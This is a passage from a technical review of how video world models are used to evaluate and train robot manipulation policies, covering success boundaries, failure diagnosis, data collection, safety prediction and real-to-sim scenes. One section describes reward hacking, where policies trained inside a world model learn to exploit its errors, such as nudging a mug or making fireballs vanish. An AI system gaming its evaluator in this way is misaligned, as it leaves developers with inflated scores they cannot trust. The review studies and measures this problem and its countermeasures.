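A policy may work with a cup in one position and fail when the cup is a few centimetres away. To find such boundaries, Zhang and colleagues took scenes in which a policy succeeded and varied one object's position, orientation or size in small steps. On RoboTwin, the steps were 4 centimetres, 20 degrees or 0.2 times the original size. They ran the policy ten times at each step and looked for neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

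They chose 60 pairs of scenes in each simulator, 20 for each kind of change, and fixed the list. Then they ran ten new trials in every scene and calculated the reference success rates from these trials alone. Reusing the original trials would have exaggerated the differences, because some of them would have been partly luck. The policy also ran ten times in every scene in each world model.

In one pair for the bottle-adjusting task, the policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's angle changed from −60° to −80°. Four of the seven world models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. Only A2World and GE-Sim predicted a fall, each of 20 percentage points.

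Across all the RoboTwin pairs, the models understated the change in success in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). These comparisons aren't independent, since all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. The figure is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because when success falls from 100% to 0%, no model can overstate the change and any imperfect prediction understates it. A model that predicted the same sharp drop one step further along would also score badly, though a developer might find its prediction quite useful.

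The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right for 68.5% of position changes, 59.0% of orientation changes and 75.8% of size changes, with ties counted as wrong. The rerun scored between 95% and 100%. Ctrl-World was the best model for size but got only 35.9% of orientation changes right, so a good result for one kind of change is weak evidence of a good result for another.

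On LIBERO, no model predicted the direction correctly more than 17.5% of the time. This seems to be partly because models predicted failure on both sides of the boundary. When a book's rotation increased from 40° to 50°, success in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, but DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim predicted 0% at both angles.

The rerun is a demanding standard here. If a policy's true success rates were 90% in one scene and 40% in the other, two independent sets of ten trials would typically disagree by about 20 points on the size of the drop. The RoboTwin reruns disagreed by 2 points or less on average, so most of these scenes must produce nearly the same outcome every time. A real robot would be less consistent, and the boundaries between success and failure would probably be more gradual.

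### Results on real robots

The G1 humanoid's four policy versions succeeded between 28% and 65% of the time at sweeping trash into a dustpan and between 28% and 78% at putting clothes in a basket. Averaged over the two tasks, the type frequency errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points, and the stage frequency errors from 33.7 to 83.4 points.

These errors are mostly lower than on RoboTwin, but there was no rerun on the G1 to compare them with. If half the trials failed, with the failures spread evenly over the four stages, two sets of 50 trials would differ by about 20 points in total through chance alone. A2World's stage error of 27.6 points for sweeping is very good by that rough standard.

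Good results on one task did not carry over to the other. A2World had the highest correlations for sweeping, 0.512 for failure types and 0.467 for stages, but only −0.209 and 0.054 for the clothes task. With four policies per task, these correlations are too uncertain to show which model is best. The RoboTwin results also did not predict how the models ranked on the G1, where DW05 had the second-highest type frequency error.

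Two real tasks are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test boundaries on the G1. The rest of the benchmark measures agreement with a simulator. The models' extra training used expert data, which probably contained few failures, so a model trained on many real failures might do better.

A separate test on a real arm compared individual trials, which is stricter than comparing frequencies because opposite errors can't cancel out. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) ran seven versions of the π0.5 policy on a table-clearing task and a variant with the destinations swapped, using 36 or 37 starting scenes per version. Its world model also infers the robot's actions from the frames it has generated, and ends a trial when the inferred actions differ too much from the commands. People who didn't know which videos were real marked each trial as a success or as a failure to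 follow the instruction, lift the object or place it.

In closed loop, the generated trial had the same outcome as the real one for 80% of lifting failures, 61% of instruction failures, 53% of successes and 31% of placing failures. The average was 56%, compared with 36% to 45% for three other world models and 25% for giving every trial the same label. Predicted and real success rates still correlated at 0.929, but that figure pools lifting, placing and instruction-following, which differ in difficulty. Tseng and colleagues didn't repeat the real trials, so some mismatches may come from ordinary variation in the robot's behavior.

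### Choosing what data to collect

Developers study failures largely to decide which demonstrations to record next. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. One of its policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so it failed about 53% of the time from those positions and less than 1% of the time from the others.

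The method starts some new training episodes at the exact positions where the robot failed, prioritizing the earliest-stage failures, and starts the others at unexplored positions. On three real tasks, final success rates were 10, 16 and 34 percentage points higher than with a standard method that spread starting positions evenly. Some of this gain came from a learned value function that chose between possible actions.

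Ankile and colleagues located the failures with real trials. If a developer instead used a world model that put the difficult quarter in the wrong place, the operator would collect data where the policy fails less than 1% of the time. Choosing positions at random would be better, since the policy would fail in 14% of those trials. In the bottle example, five of the seven world models would have given a developer no reason to collect demonstrations at −80°.

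Predictions about broader conditions can still be useful. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited photographs to change conditions such as lighting or table height, then measured how unfamiliar the edited images were to the policy, without generating any video. Collecting data in the three conditions where they predicted the policy would do worst made it two to seven times as successful there. Success also rose two- to fivefold in conditions where they had collected no data, so some of the benefit probably came from more varied data in general.

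Google DeepMind used generated videos to diagnose how its best policy failed with unfamiliar objects. Many of the failures in the videos came from the robot going to a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it headed for a banana. Google DeepMind doesn't report how many of the real robot's failures were of this kind.

Such mistakes should be easier to predict than a poor grip, because the policy often chooses its target before it touches anything, while the generated images are still close to the starting photograph. The evidence is mixed. Four of the seven world models on RoboTwin had higher correlations for planning failures than for execution failures, but in the table-clearing test, instruction failures matched less often than lifting failures. A developer can check such a diagnosis with a few real trials before collecting data. If the policy really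 goes to the wrong object 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that it will do so at least once in ten trials.

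## Policies that score well by exploiting the model's errors

Most of the policies in the comparisons with real robots were trained without the world model under test. But when a developer uses the model's scores to choose or train a policy, the process favours policies that score highly, and a high score can come from good performance or from the model's errors. An evaluator that is accurate for ordinary policies can therefore be badly wrong about the highest-scoring policy.

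### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints all succeed 50% of the time on the real robot, and a world model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning checkpoint appears to succeed about 69% of the time. The winner's apparent success rate would be 62% with five checkpoints and 75% with 100. Real trials have the same problem, since 25 trials per checkpoint give a standard error of 10 percentage points. But generated trials are easier to run, so developers can compare many more candidates.

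Real checkpoints usually differ in their true success rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the checkpoint with the highest score will, on average, score about 71% but have a true success rate of about 54%. The best of the 20 checkpoints would succeed about 59% of the time. Choosing the highest scorer still helps a little, but its score overstates its true success rate by about 17 points.

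Scoring the winning checkpoint again in new generated trials removes error from running too few trials, but not any error the world model repeats whenever it simulates that checkpoint.

With enough candidates, selection can even make the result worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows this outside robotics by generating N candidates and keeping the one that a learned verifier scores highest. The chosen candidate's true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. With a sound, execution-based check in place of the learned verifier, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83. Independent normal errors can't produce the fall under the learned verifier. It happens when the largest errors belong to bad candidates, which become more likely to turn up as N grows.

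### The Doom experiment of 2018

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of the problem in training in *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs and is scored by the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this network.

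In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the actual game. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in each predicted frame.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
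| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that scored almost perfectly in the world model were no better than random play. Anyone who chose the temperature by the score in the world model would have picked the worst setting for the real game.

Exploitation doesn't explain the whole gap at temperature 0.10, because the model's monsters never shoot at that setting, whatever the controller does, so nearly any policy would get a high score. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation because they depended on how the controller moved. More randomness made such tricks less reliable and the simulated game harder, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the actual game than in the model. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber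 thought made exploits easier to find. A VLA usually receives only the generated images, but errors in those images are enough to mislead training.

### How training finds the errors

Most of the recent robot studies train with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The trainer runs the policy several times from the same starting image and gives each trial a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then calculates an advantage,

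A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes the actions in trials with a positive advantage more likely. If one trial in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.5 and that of the others is about −0.35. The formula works the same way if the one "success" is a mug that rose after the gripper missed it.

A made-up example shows how quickly training can favour a behaviour that exploits the model's errors. A policy tries to grasp a mug properly in 99% of trials, and half of these attempts succeed, both in reality and in the model. In the other 1%, it nudges the mug with a closed gripper, which never works in reality but succeeds 90% of the time in the model. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its success rate in the model, then rescales the two frequencies to add up to 100%.

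| Rounds of training | Trials with the nudge | Success in the model | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% | 11% |

Before training, the model's score is off by less than one point, so comparing it with real trials then would not have revealed the problem. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing simulators with policies optimised inside them, because such policies can reveal errors that passive tests miss.

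Training also takes the policy into unfamiliar states. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. These errors can raise or lower the reward, but training reinforces only those that raise it.

### What robot studies have observed

*World-VLA-Loop* gives the most concrete robot example. One of its tasks was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in the world model, the policy tended to move in front of the cube, a motion whose results the model predicted poorly. The paper calls this reward hacking but doesn't report how often it happened. Real-world success on the task still rose from 26.7% to 40.0% in that round, so the policy also learned something useful.

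*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plots success during training both in its world model and in the LIBERO simulator, which served as the real environment. Success in the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. If the model's error rates had stayed fixed, any overestimate should have shrunk as the policy improved, because a better policy has fewer failures that the model can show as successes. A growing gap therefore suggests that the errors became more favourable to the policy. Some of the gap may have another cause, since part of the training started midway through the task.

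Other studies cite exploitation as a motive for their methods but don't measure it. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) says that its learned judge effectively mitigates reward hacking, citing an F1 score above 0.95. But even a perfect judge would reward false successes generated by the video model. *World-VLA-Loop* raises a similar objection to two other systems from 2025, because their rewards depend on generated video that may be wrong. World-Env has a vision-language model judge the generated frames, and VLA-RFT bases its reward on visual similarity.

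*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for video that looks unreliable, and *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends WoVR to several cameras and longer tasks. Neither study isolates how much a policy gained by exploiting the model's errors.

| System | Success of trained policies inside the model | Success outside, before → after | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
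| WMPO, Zhu and colleagues | No figure | Real insertion task: 53% → 70% | World model trained on the starting policy's own trials |
| World-VLA-Loop | Curves only | Real cup task: 13.3% → 36.7% → 50.0%; real cube task: 26.7% → 40.0% → 53.3% | World model retrained between rounds |
| WoVR, Jiang and colleagues | Curves only | LIBERO: 40.5% → 69.5%; real Panda arm: 51.1% → 80.0% | Retraining, and starts midway through the task |
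| WoVR+, Zhou and colleagues | No figure | Six real tasks: 39.2% → 55.8%; real phone packaging: 30% → 75% | Starts from recorded states, at every stage for phone packaging |
| HaWMPO, Chen and colleagues | No figure | LIBERO: 48.7% → 63.7%; two real tasks: 67.5% → 80.0% | Lower reward for doubtful video |

The policies improved outside the model in all five studies, so exploitation evidently doesn't make this kind of training useless. But the real-world tests are small, and WMPO's gain, for example, is only five more successes in 30 trials. The figures missing from the second column matter more for evaluation, because they would show how far to trust a model's score for a policy trained inside it.

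The gains also depend on what the model predicts well. Guo and colleagues used data generated by Ctrl-World to raise success on unfamiliar instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%, but they don't expect the model to be accurate enough to improve physical skill on familiar instructions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) applied the same training procedure in two world models. Real-world success at packing a box rose from 40% to 60% with WorldSync, the study's own model, and stayed at 40% with Ctrl-World. With 25 trials per result, that difference could be chance. The policy may have failed to improve with Ctrl-World simply because the model provided a poor training signal, so the result isn't evidence of exploitation.

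Later checkpoints don't always get inflated scores. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compares generated and real success rates for a policy trained on expert data and for checkpoints from two later rounds. The generated rates were 9 points too low on average, and the second-round result for peeling a cucumber was off by 26 points.

### Retraining on the new policy's trials

The most direct remedy is to run the improved policy on the real robot, add those trials to the world model's training data, and continue training. If the policy has learned to nudge the mug, the new recordings show the nudges failing.

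Jiang and colleagues tested whether the source of the data matters. On two LIBERO task suites, a world model trained on 1,500 trials of the starting policy led to a success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more trials of the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The curves for the world model and the simulator also moved closer together after retraining. In *World-VLA-Loop*, a second round with a retrained model added four successes in 30 trials on each real task. That study restarted each round of policy training from the original policy, so the second policy didn't carry over behavior learned in the first round.

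Retraining catches an exploit only after the policy has used it on the robot. If a thousand trials are spread evenly over ten tasks, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of a task's trials has a 37% chance of never appearing in that task's 100. The next round of training can then amplify the missed behaviour or produce another exploit. A survey of language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model slows the growth of such errors but brings smaller gains each time. The same may well be true of video models. Each round also requires more of the real trials that developers hoped to avoid.

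### Short trials from real starting states

Some systems limit the build-up of errors by starting trials midway through the task from recorded images. WoVR starts some of its trials near the point where the original policy tends to fail. Its success rate on the two LIBERO suites was 82.5% with these starts and 79.7% without them.

Zhou and colleagues tested a four-stage phone-packaging task that lasts about 70 seconds and ends with closing the lid. When their model generated everything from the first image, it increasingly overestimated success at the later stages. When they started each stage from recorded images and multiplied the stage success rates together, the estimates followed the real results more closely. Over six other combinations of task and policy, the study's estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, so a high correlation does little to rule out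 overestimates in long trials.

Training that started equally often from each stage raised real-world success from 30% to 75%, but using real starting states wasn't enough by itself. When the trainer instead chose stages in proportion to how often the policy would reach them, the last stage got less practice and overall success fell to 20%. That policy completed only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached the last stage, compared with 6 of 7 for the original policy.

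Zhu and colleagues argue that short trials can make reward hacking more likely because an accurate reward is harder to define for them. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by training a separate success judge for each stage, which requires people to mark where the stages begin and end.

Starting from a real image also can't prevent an error in the first second. If the trial begins just before a grasp, the model can still show the object rising after the robot misses it. Evaluating stages separately also doesn't properly test the transitions between them. A policy could earn full reward for placing the phone at an angle that makes the lid hard to close, but the next stage would start from a recording in which the phone lies straight.

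### Penalties for doubtful video

MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertain predictions, which can be identified by training an ensemble of world models and checking where their predictions disagree. An exploit that depends on one network's peculiarities probably won't work in the others. But if none of the training recordings show a missed grasp, every model may show the mug rising even when the gripper misses it, and their predictions will agree. Training several large video models also takes a lot of compute. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that uncertainty estimates would reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

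Chen and colleagues use one additional network instead. It looks at each eight-frame clip and the actions behind it, and predicts a hallucination score H from 0 to 1. The reward then becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train this network, they compared generated clips with real ones on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. They acknowledge that these measures only stand in for physical validity. A smooth, sharp video of an impossible grasp could get a low hallucination score.

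GRPO's normalization can also cancel the penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.6, a false success still gets a reward of 0.82, while a failure gets 0. If the false success is the only apparent success in its group, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves its advantage at about 2.5, the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore helps only when the group also contains a more believable success. In the LIBERO tests, HaWMPO's average was 2.8 points above WoVR's without retraining. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each task suite, so some of that small lead may come from tuning.

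Developers can also keep the policy's actions closer to those the model handles well. During training, they add random noise to the actions so that the policy tries new things, but adding independent noise to every action makes the arm jitter. Zhou and colleagues instead applied one random offset to a whole chunk of actions. After 50 updates on two simulated tasks, success rates from random starting states were 92% and 94%, compared with 74% and 86% for independent noise. Sharing the offset reduces errors caused by jitter but does not prevent exploits that use smooth motion.

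### A separate model for evaluation

A world model used for training shouldn't also supply the final score, because the policy may have learned to exploit its errors. In the mug example, the trained policy scored 81% in its own model. In a second model where the nudge succeeds only 10% of the time, it would score 19%, close to the real 11%. But if the second model has nearly the same flaw and the nudge succeeds 80% of the time, the policy would score 73%, and the check would fail to expose the exploit.

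The value of a second model therefore depends on how different its errors are. WoVR, WoVR+ and the visuo-tactile model built by Xing and colleagues all start from the same video generator, Wan 2.2, so two of them fine-tuned on the same recordings could easily share a flaw. It also matters whether the classifier that judges a policy was used to train it. Xing and colleagues use one frozen classifier both to shape their world model's predictions and to reward the policies they train in it. Real-world success rose from 59.1% to 70.8%, so the training worked, but that classifier's rating of the resulting policy wouldn't be independent evidence.

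None of these studies tests whether a second world model would have caught an exploit, so the case for separation rests mainly on reasoning. The second model also becomes a weaker check with repeated use, because a developer who keeps revising a policy until it does well there is also selecting for policies that benefit from that model's errors.

Real trials don't share the video model's errors, so Jin and colleagues rank world models as training environments by how well the trained policies perform outside them. Twenty real trials would expose a policy that scores 81% in the model but succeeds 11% of the time in reality, but they would usually miss an overestimate of 10 points.

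## Predicting collisions, breakage, spills and other unsafe outcomes

Some real trials are too dangerous to run. For example, a developer can't ask a volunteer to reach across the table to test whether a robot will hit their hand. Google DeepMind points out that staging such scenes can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people, and is often infeasible. Nobody gets hurt in a generated trial, so a developer can run a policy next to a hand, a knife or a full glass as often as they like.

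Mei and colleagues divide robot safety into physical safety, which means avoiding collisions, and semantic safety, which means avoiding actions that are harmful by common sense, such as tossing a sharp object towards someone. Even physical safety may require limits on distance, speed and contact force together to protect a person, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot hit, broke or spilled something. For *SafeCasa* (2026), two people labelled rollouts of household pick-and-place tasks separately for task outcome and safety. In one test set, 42 of the 71 failed rollouts were unsafe and 29 were safe, so an evaluator can't assume that a failed rollout was unsafe. The annotators found very light contacts and short falls hard to classify.

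### Google DeepMind's search for unsafe behaviour

Google DeepMind's procedure starts with machine-generated scenarios, each pairing a request to the robot with an image of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, then filters them. It keeps a scenario only if the scene contains a hazard, the safe course of action depends on both the image and the request, and the request leaves the robot a choice. For example, the request might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe, or the robot might have to choose a safe place to put something, a safe grip on a knife, or a path around a person.

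The team excludes requests that are clearly dangerous from the wording alone, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A filter could reject those without running any policy.

An image editor creates altered scenes by drawing new objects into a real photograph from the overhead camera. A version of Veo 2 trained for this purpose then uses the edited photograph to generate matching views for the other three cameras. The policy then acts in closed loop, and people inspect the video.

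Google DeepMind describes two of the unsafe behaviours it found, both from the policy that did best in ordinary scenes. The robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block after being told "Quick, grab the red block!" It also closed a laptop when told to, without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

These discoveries are useful, but they are examples. Google DeepMind doesn't report how many scenes it tried, how many looked unsafe, or how many of those it rebuilt, so the rates of hits and false alarms are unknown. The miss rate is also unknown. Measuring it would require rebuilding scenes in which the generated trial looked safe and counting how often the real robot did something dangerous.

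The two cases were also fairly easy for the video model. The policy produced the commands to reach past the hand and to close the lid, and the model only had to show the arm following them. It didn't have to predict how hard the gripper would press or whether the screen would crack. People recognised the danger by watching the video.

### Forecasting failure from edited photographs

The forecasts that Majumdar and colleagues used to choose training data need no simulated trial. The researchers call their method predictive red teaming, after the practice of having a team play the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. For each change in conditions, they edit 100 photographs taken at the start of ordinary trials. Then they compare the policy network's internal representation of each edited photograph with its representations of ordinary ones, and flag the photograph as an anomaly if the distance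 exceeds a threshold. The forecast is

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited photographs flagged.

The threshold is set to match the policy's known failure rate. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the threshold should flag about 35% of photographs taken in those conditions. If it then flagged 90% of photographs taken at a different table height, the predicted success rate there would be 10%.

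The team checked the forecasts with more than 500 real trials covering twelve changes, including coloured lighting, new backgrounds, added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues regard 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 real trials per condition. That seems generous, because that noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, which also means the 10-point error is about as low as this test could show.

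This method takes few resources to find conditions that make a policy fail, and its accuracy is better documented than that of Google DeepMind's safety search. But it doesn't predict harm. For example, one policy did about as well with a person standing near the table as without, and that result would be the same whether or not the arm brushed against the person. The method also can't detect changes that don't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object.

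### Why harm is harder to predict than failure

Hidden quantities such as grip force matter even more for predicting harm. A hot pan can look just like a cold one, and a fragile glass can crack from a knock that would leave a sturdier one intact.

Accidents are rare in robot recordings because operators try to avoid them. A model with an optimistic bias will tend to show a risky action ending harmlessly, as it usually does. Google DeepMind also filters unsafe content out of Veo's general training videos, which may leave the model with fewer examples of things going wrong.

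An accident count can be low simply because the robot hardly moves and so has few chances to hit anything. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), which scores generated robot videos for collisions, notes that one model may have scored well because it generated little movement.

### Tests on documented accidents

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether video models show harm. Its 909 test cases cover homes, laboratories and factories, and draw on accident reports and official safety guidance. In one typical case, a robot drops frozen food into hot oil, which can splatter violently and catch fire. Each video generator received a starting image and an instruction that described the action but not the result. Three people then scored whether the video preserved the scene, showed the risky action, and showed the documented harm at the right severity.

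The table counts only cases in which the scene and the action were correct.

| Video generator | Harm shown, best of eight videos | Harm shown, all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Sora 2 | 17.3% | 9.8% |
| Wan2.5, SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and WoW | 0% | 0% |

WoW, which is built for robots, showed the documented harm in none of its 242 qualifying cases. The same generators could depict many of the hazards when the instruction stated the outcome, so the main problem seems to be predicting that an accident will happen.

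A risky action doesn't always cause an accident, so a perfect model wouldn't necessarily score 100%. But when Lai and colleagues re-examined 1,385 videos that had scored zero for harm, they found another plausible hazard in only 8.5% of them and nothing harmful in the rest. The clips lasted only five to eight seconds, so some accidents may also have come too late to appear. The larger limitation for policy evaluation is that these generators took text prompts, and nobody has run the same test with robot commands. Commercial safeguards could also hinder such tests, as Sora 2 refused 42% of the requests.

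*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. In one example, a box at a table edge is a few millimetres short of its tipping point in the first image and a few millimetres past it in the second, so it falls only in the second. A model passes a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. The best of 11 models passed 18.3% of the pairs, averaged over real-looking and simulated scenes, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

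A model can score below chance because one that always shows the box staying put passes on no pairs. Unclear videos also counted as wrong. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model passed on 73.7%. These tests didn't involve robot actions either, but they are relevant when a policy leaves a mug overhanging a shelf. The generated trial is weak evidence about whether the mug will fall.

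### Spills and liquids

Most measurements involving liquids don't cover spills. *WMEval* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce sloshing in a moving bottle, but excludes pouring and splashing. *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (2026) lists errors in the Wan 2.1 generator that would ruin a spill test. For example, the volume of liquid can change suddenly, and the level in a cup can fail to rise as liquid pours in, so the cup can't overflow.

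爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026) reports that the robot world model WALL-SS simulated a 60-second pouring task with an error in the arm's position of less than 0.5% of the image diagonal. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't measure how accurately the model simulated the water. More promisingly, the model's developers kept slips and collisions in the training data.

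A team can also collect harmless spills on purpose. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a world model to help a real robot avoid spilling sweets from an open bag. Of its 1,300 recordings, 150 showed the robot lifting the bag and spilling the sweets. A team can't do the same for dangerous spills, such as boiling water onto a person, and a model trained on sweets may not predict how water behaves.

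### Hazards in the next second

Better error rates come from safety monitors, which predict the result of a robot's next movement and can stop it. They look only about a second ahead, so their accuracy doesn't apply to whole trials, but they show what a world model adds.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that contains a small video generator. Before each movement, the generator predicts an image of the result, and a separate network estimates the risk from that image, the current images and the commands. To train this network, the team altered expert demonstrations to cause collisions, slips and drops, mostly in simulators. They took the labels from recorded contacts and object heights, so they didn't have to judge from video whether the gripper had touched the table. About 29% of the 25,434 training examples were hazardous.

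On 1,352 new examples, the monitor caught 92.5% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of the safe movements. On four unfamiliar tasks, its balanced accuracy fell from 92.1% to 75.9%. In staged scenes with a real arm, it cut the number of hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60. Without the predicted images, 13 runs were hazardous.

The predicted images improved balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for slips and falls but only 2.6 points for contacts. Shan and colleagues explain that most contacts can already be inferred from the commanded position, while a slip appears only in the outcome. The results of 400 simulated trials support this explanation. A purely geometric check reduced contact accidents from 52 to 11 but drops only from 56 to 49, whereas the learned monitor reduced drops to 25. A developer worried about an arm hitting a fixed object may therefore do better with a three-dimensional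 model of the scene than with generated video.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) predicts failed grasps rather than injuries. In 50 live trials per object, its monitor caught 88% of failed cup grasps and wrongly stopped 8% of good ones. For boxes, it caught every failure but wrongly stopped 25% of good grasps.

Such false-alarm rates become a serious problem when accidents are rare. Nearly half of the new examples in the WAtcher test were hazardous. If only one movement in 1,000 were hazardous, the same monitor would catch about 9 of the 10 hazards in 10,000 movements and raise about 809 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. A developer who searches thousands of ordinary generated trials for accidents should also expect most alarms to be false, even with a fairly accurate model.

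In unfamiliar situations, world models can again make the opposite error and predict outcomes that are too safe. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model predicted that the robot would jump from a failure straight into a safe state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such optimism delays a monitor's intervention when the robot needs it, and proposes making the monitor more cautious whenever recent predictions have been wrong. This works on a real robot, which keeps supplying new observations, but not in a fully generated trial, which has no real observations to compare with the predictions.

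### What a run without accidents can show

Suppose a policy causes an accident in a share p of its trials. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit, which is close to 3/n when n is large:

p ≤ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without an accident, the limit is 0.1%. This assumes that every accident would have been visible. If the world model shows only a share s of the real accidents, they appear at a rate of sp, and the limit becomes

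p ≤ 3/(sn).

If s is 20%, the same 3,000 clean trials give a limit of 0.5%, which is five times weaker. If s were 14.7%, Veo 3.1's figure for documented accidents across all its videos, the limit would be 0.68%. If s is zero, clean trials set no limit, however many the developer generates.

To estimate s, the developer has to check how many real or safely staged accidents the model reproduces. Generating more trials doesn't help, because a safe policy and a model that never shows accidents produce the same clean videos. If the model reproduces 6 out of 30 accidents, s is probably between 10% and 37%, and a cautious developer would use the lower figure, which gives a limit of 30/n. A separate estimate for each kind of accident would be better, because a model might show most collisions with a hand but no burns, and an average would hide the missing burns.

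The limit also applies only if each kind of scene is as common in the generated set as in real use. Red-team scenes don't meet this condition, because people choose them for their danger. Suppose the robot touches a person's hand in 20% of scenes where the person reaches for the same block, and such scenes come up once in 1,000 tasks. Such accidents would then happen about once in 5,000 tasks. The world model can help estimate the 20%, but the one in 1,000 has to come from observing how people use the robot.

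### The comparison with driving

Generated safety tests are most advanced in driving, where developers have large fleets and detailed crash statistics. Autonomous Vehicle International gives the US crash rate as about one per 535,000 miles. By the rule above, about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a car is no worse than that. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* puts Waymo's total at nearly 200 million autonomous miles, more than enough to measure ordinary crashes.

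Real driving provides too few examples of rare crashes. Only 0.064% of US crashes involve hitting a tree, or about one per 840 million miles. Waymo (2026) therefore uses its world model to generate rare situations before its cars encounter them on the road. The British company Wayve launched its own model, GAIA-3, for a similar purpose in December 2025 (James, 2025).

Even for driving, the value of generated tests as formal evidence is unsettled. EVMagz describes DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project in which Wayve and the University of Warwick are investigating whether models like GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation. The case is weaker for robot arms because there are far fewer recorded accidents to check a model against.

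### Generated accidents and generated safe runs

An accident in a generated video is a good reason to run a real test. Although the images are artificial, the commands are the policy's real output, so the video trial shows that the policy will make that movement when it receives those images. The evidence is strongest when the dangerous movement comes early, before the video has drifted from reality, and when the harm follows directly from where the arm goes. If the accident depends on an object slipping or bouncing, it could easily be the video model's mistake. A real test with a dummy hand or an old laptop is an inexpensive way to check whether the accident would happen.

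A safe run in a generated video is limited evidence that the real run would be safe. If the arm stays 30 centimetres away from a person's hand, the video is fair evidence that the arm wouldn't hit the hand in the same real scene, because world models predict the arm's path comparatively well. But if the robot carries a full cup of hot coffee past the hand and nothing spills, the video is almost no evidence of safety until someone has shown that the model can generate a spill when one would really happen.

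## Reconstructed physics scenes compared with generated video

A developer can also test a policy by scanning the real workspace, rebuilding it as 3D geometry in a physics engine, and running the policy there. Researchers call this real-to-sim evaluation. It avoids most of the hand-building that made older simulators slow to set up. The engine computes motion from shapes, masses and friction, so a mug normally stays on the table when the gripper misses it.

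### From a phone video to a physics scene

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *PolaRiS*. The user films the workspace for two to five minutes and films the robot separately. A printed board of known size in the scene provides the scale. Software works out where the camera was for each frame, then fits a Gaussian splat, a cloud of small coloured patches with soft edges. It adjusts the position, tilt, size, colour and opacity of every patch until the cloud matches the real frames from the same viewpoints. The software can then draw the scene from new angles, such as those of a moving wrist camera.

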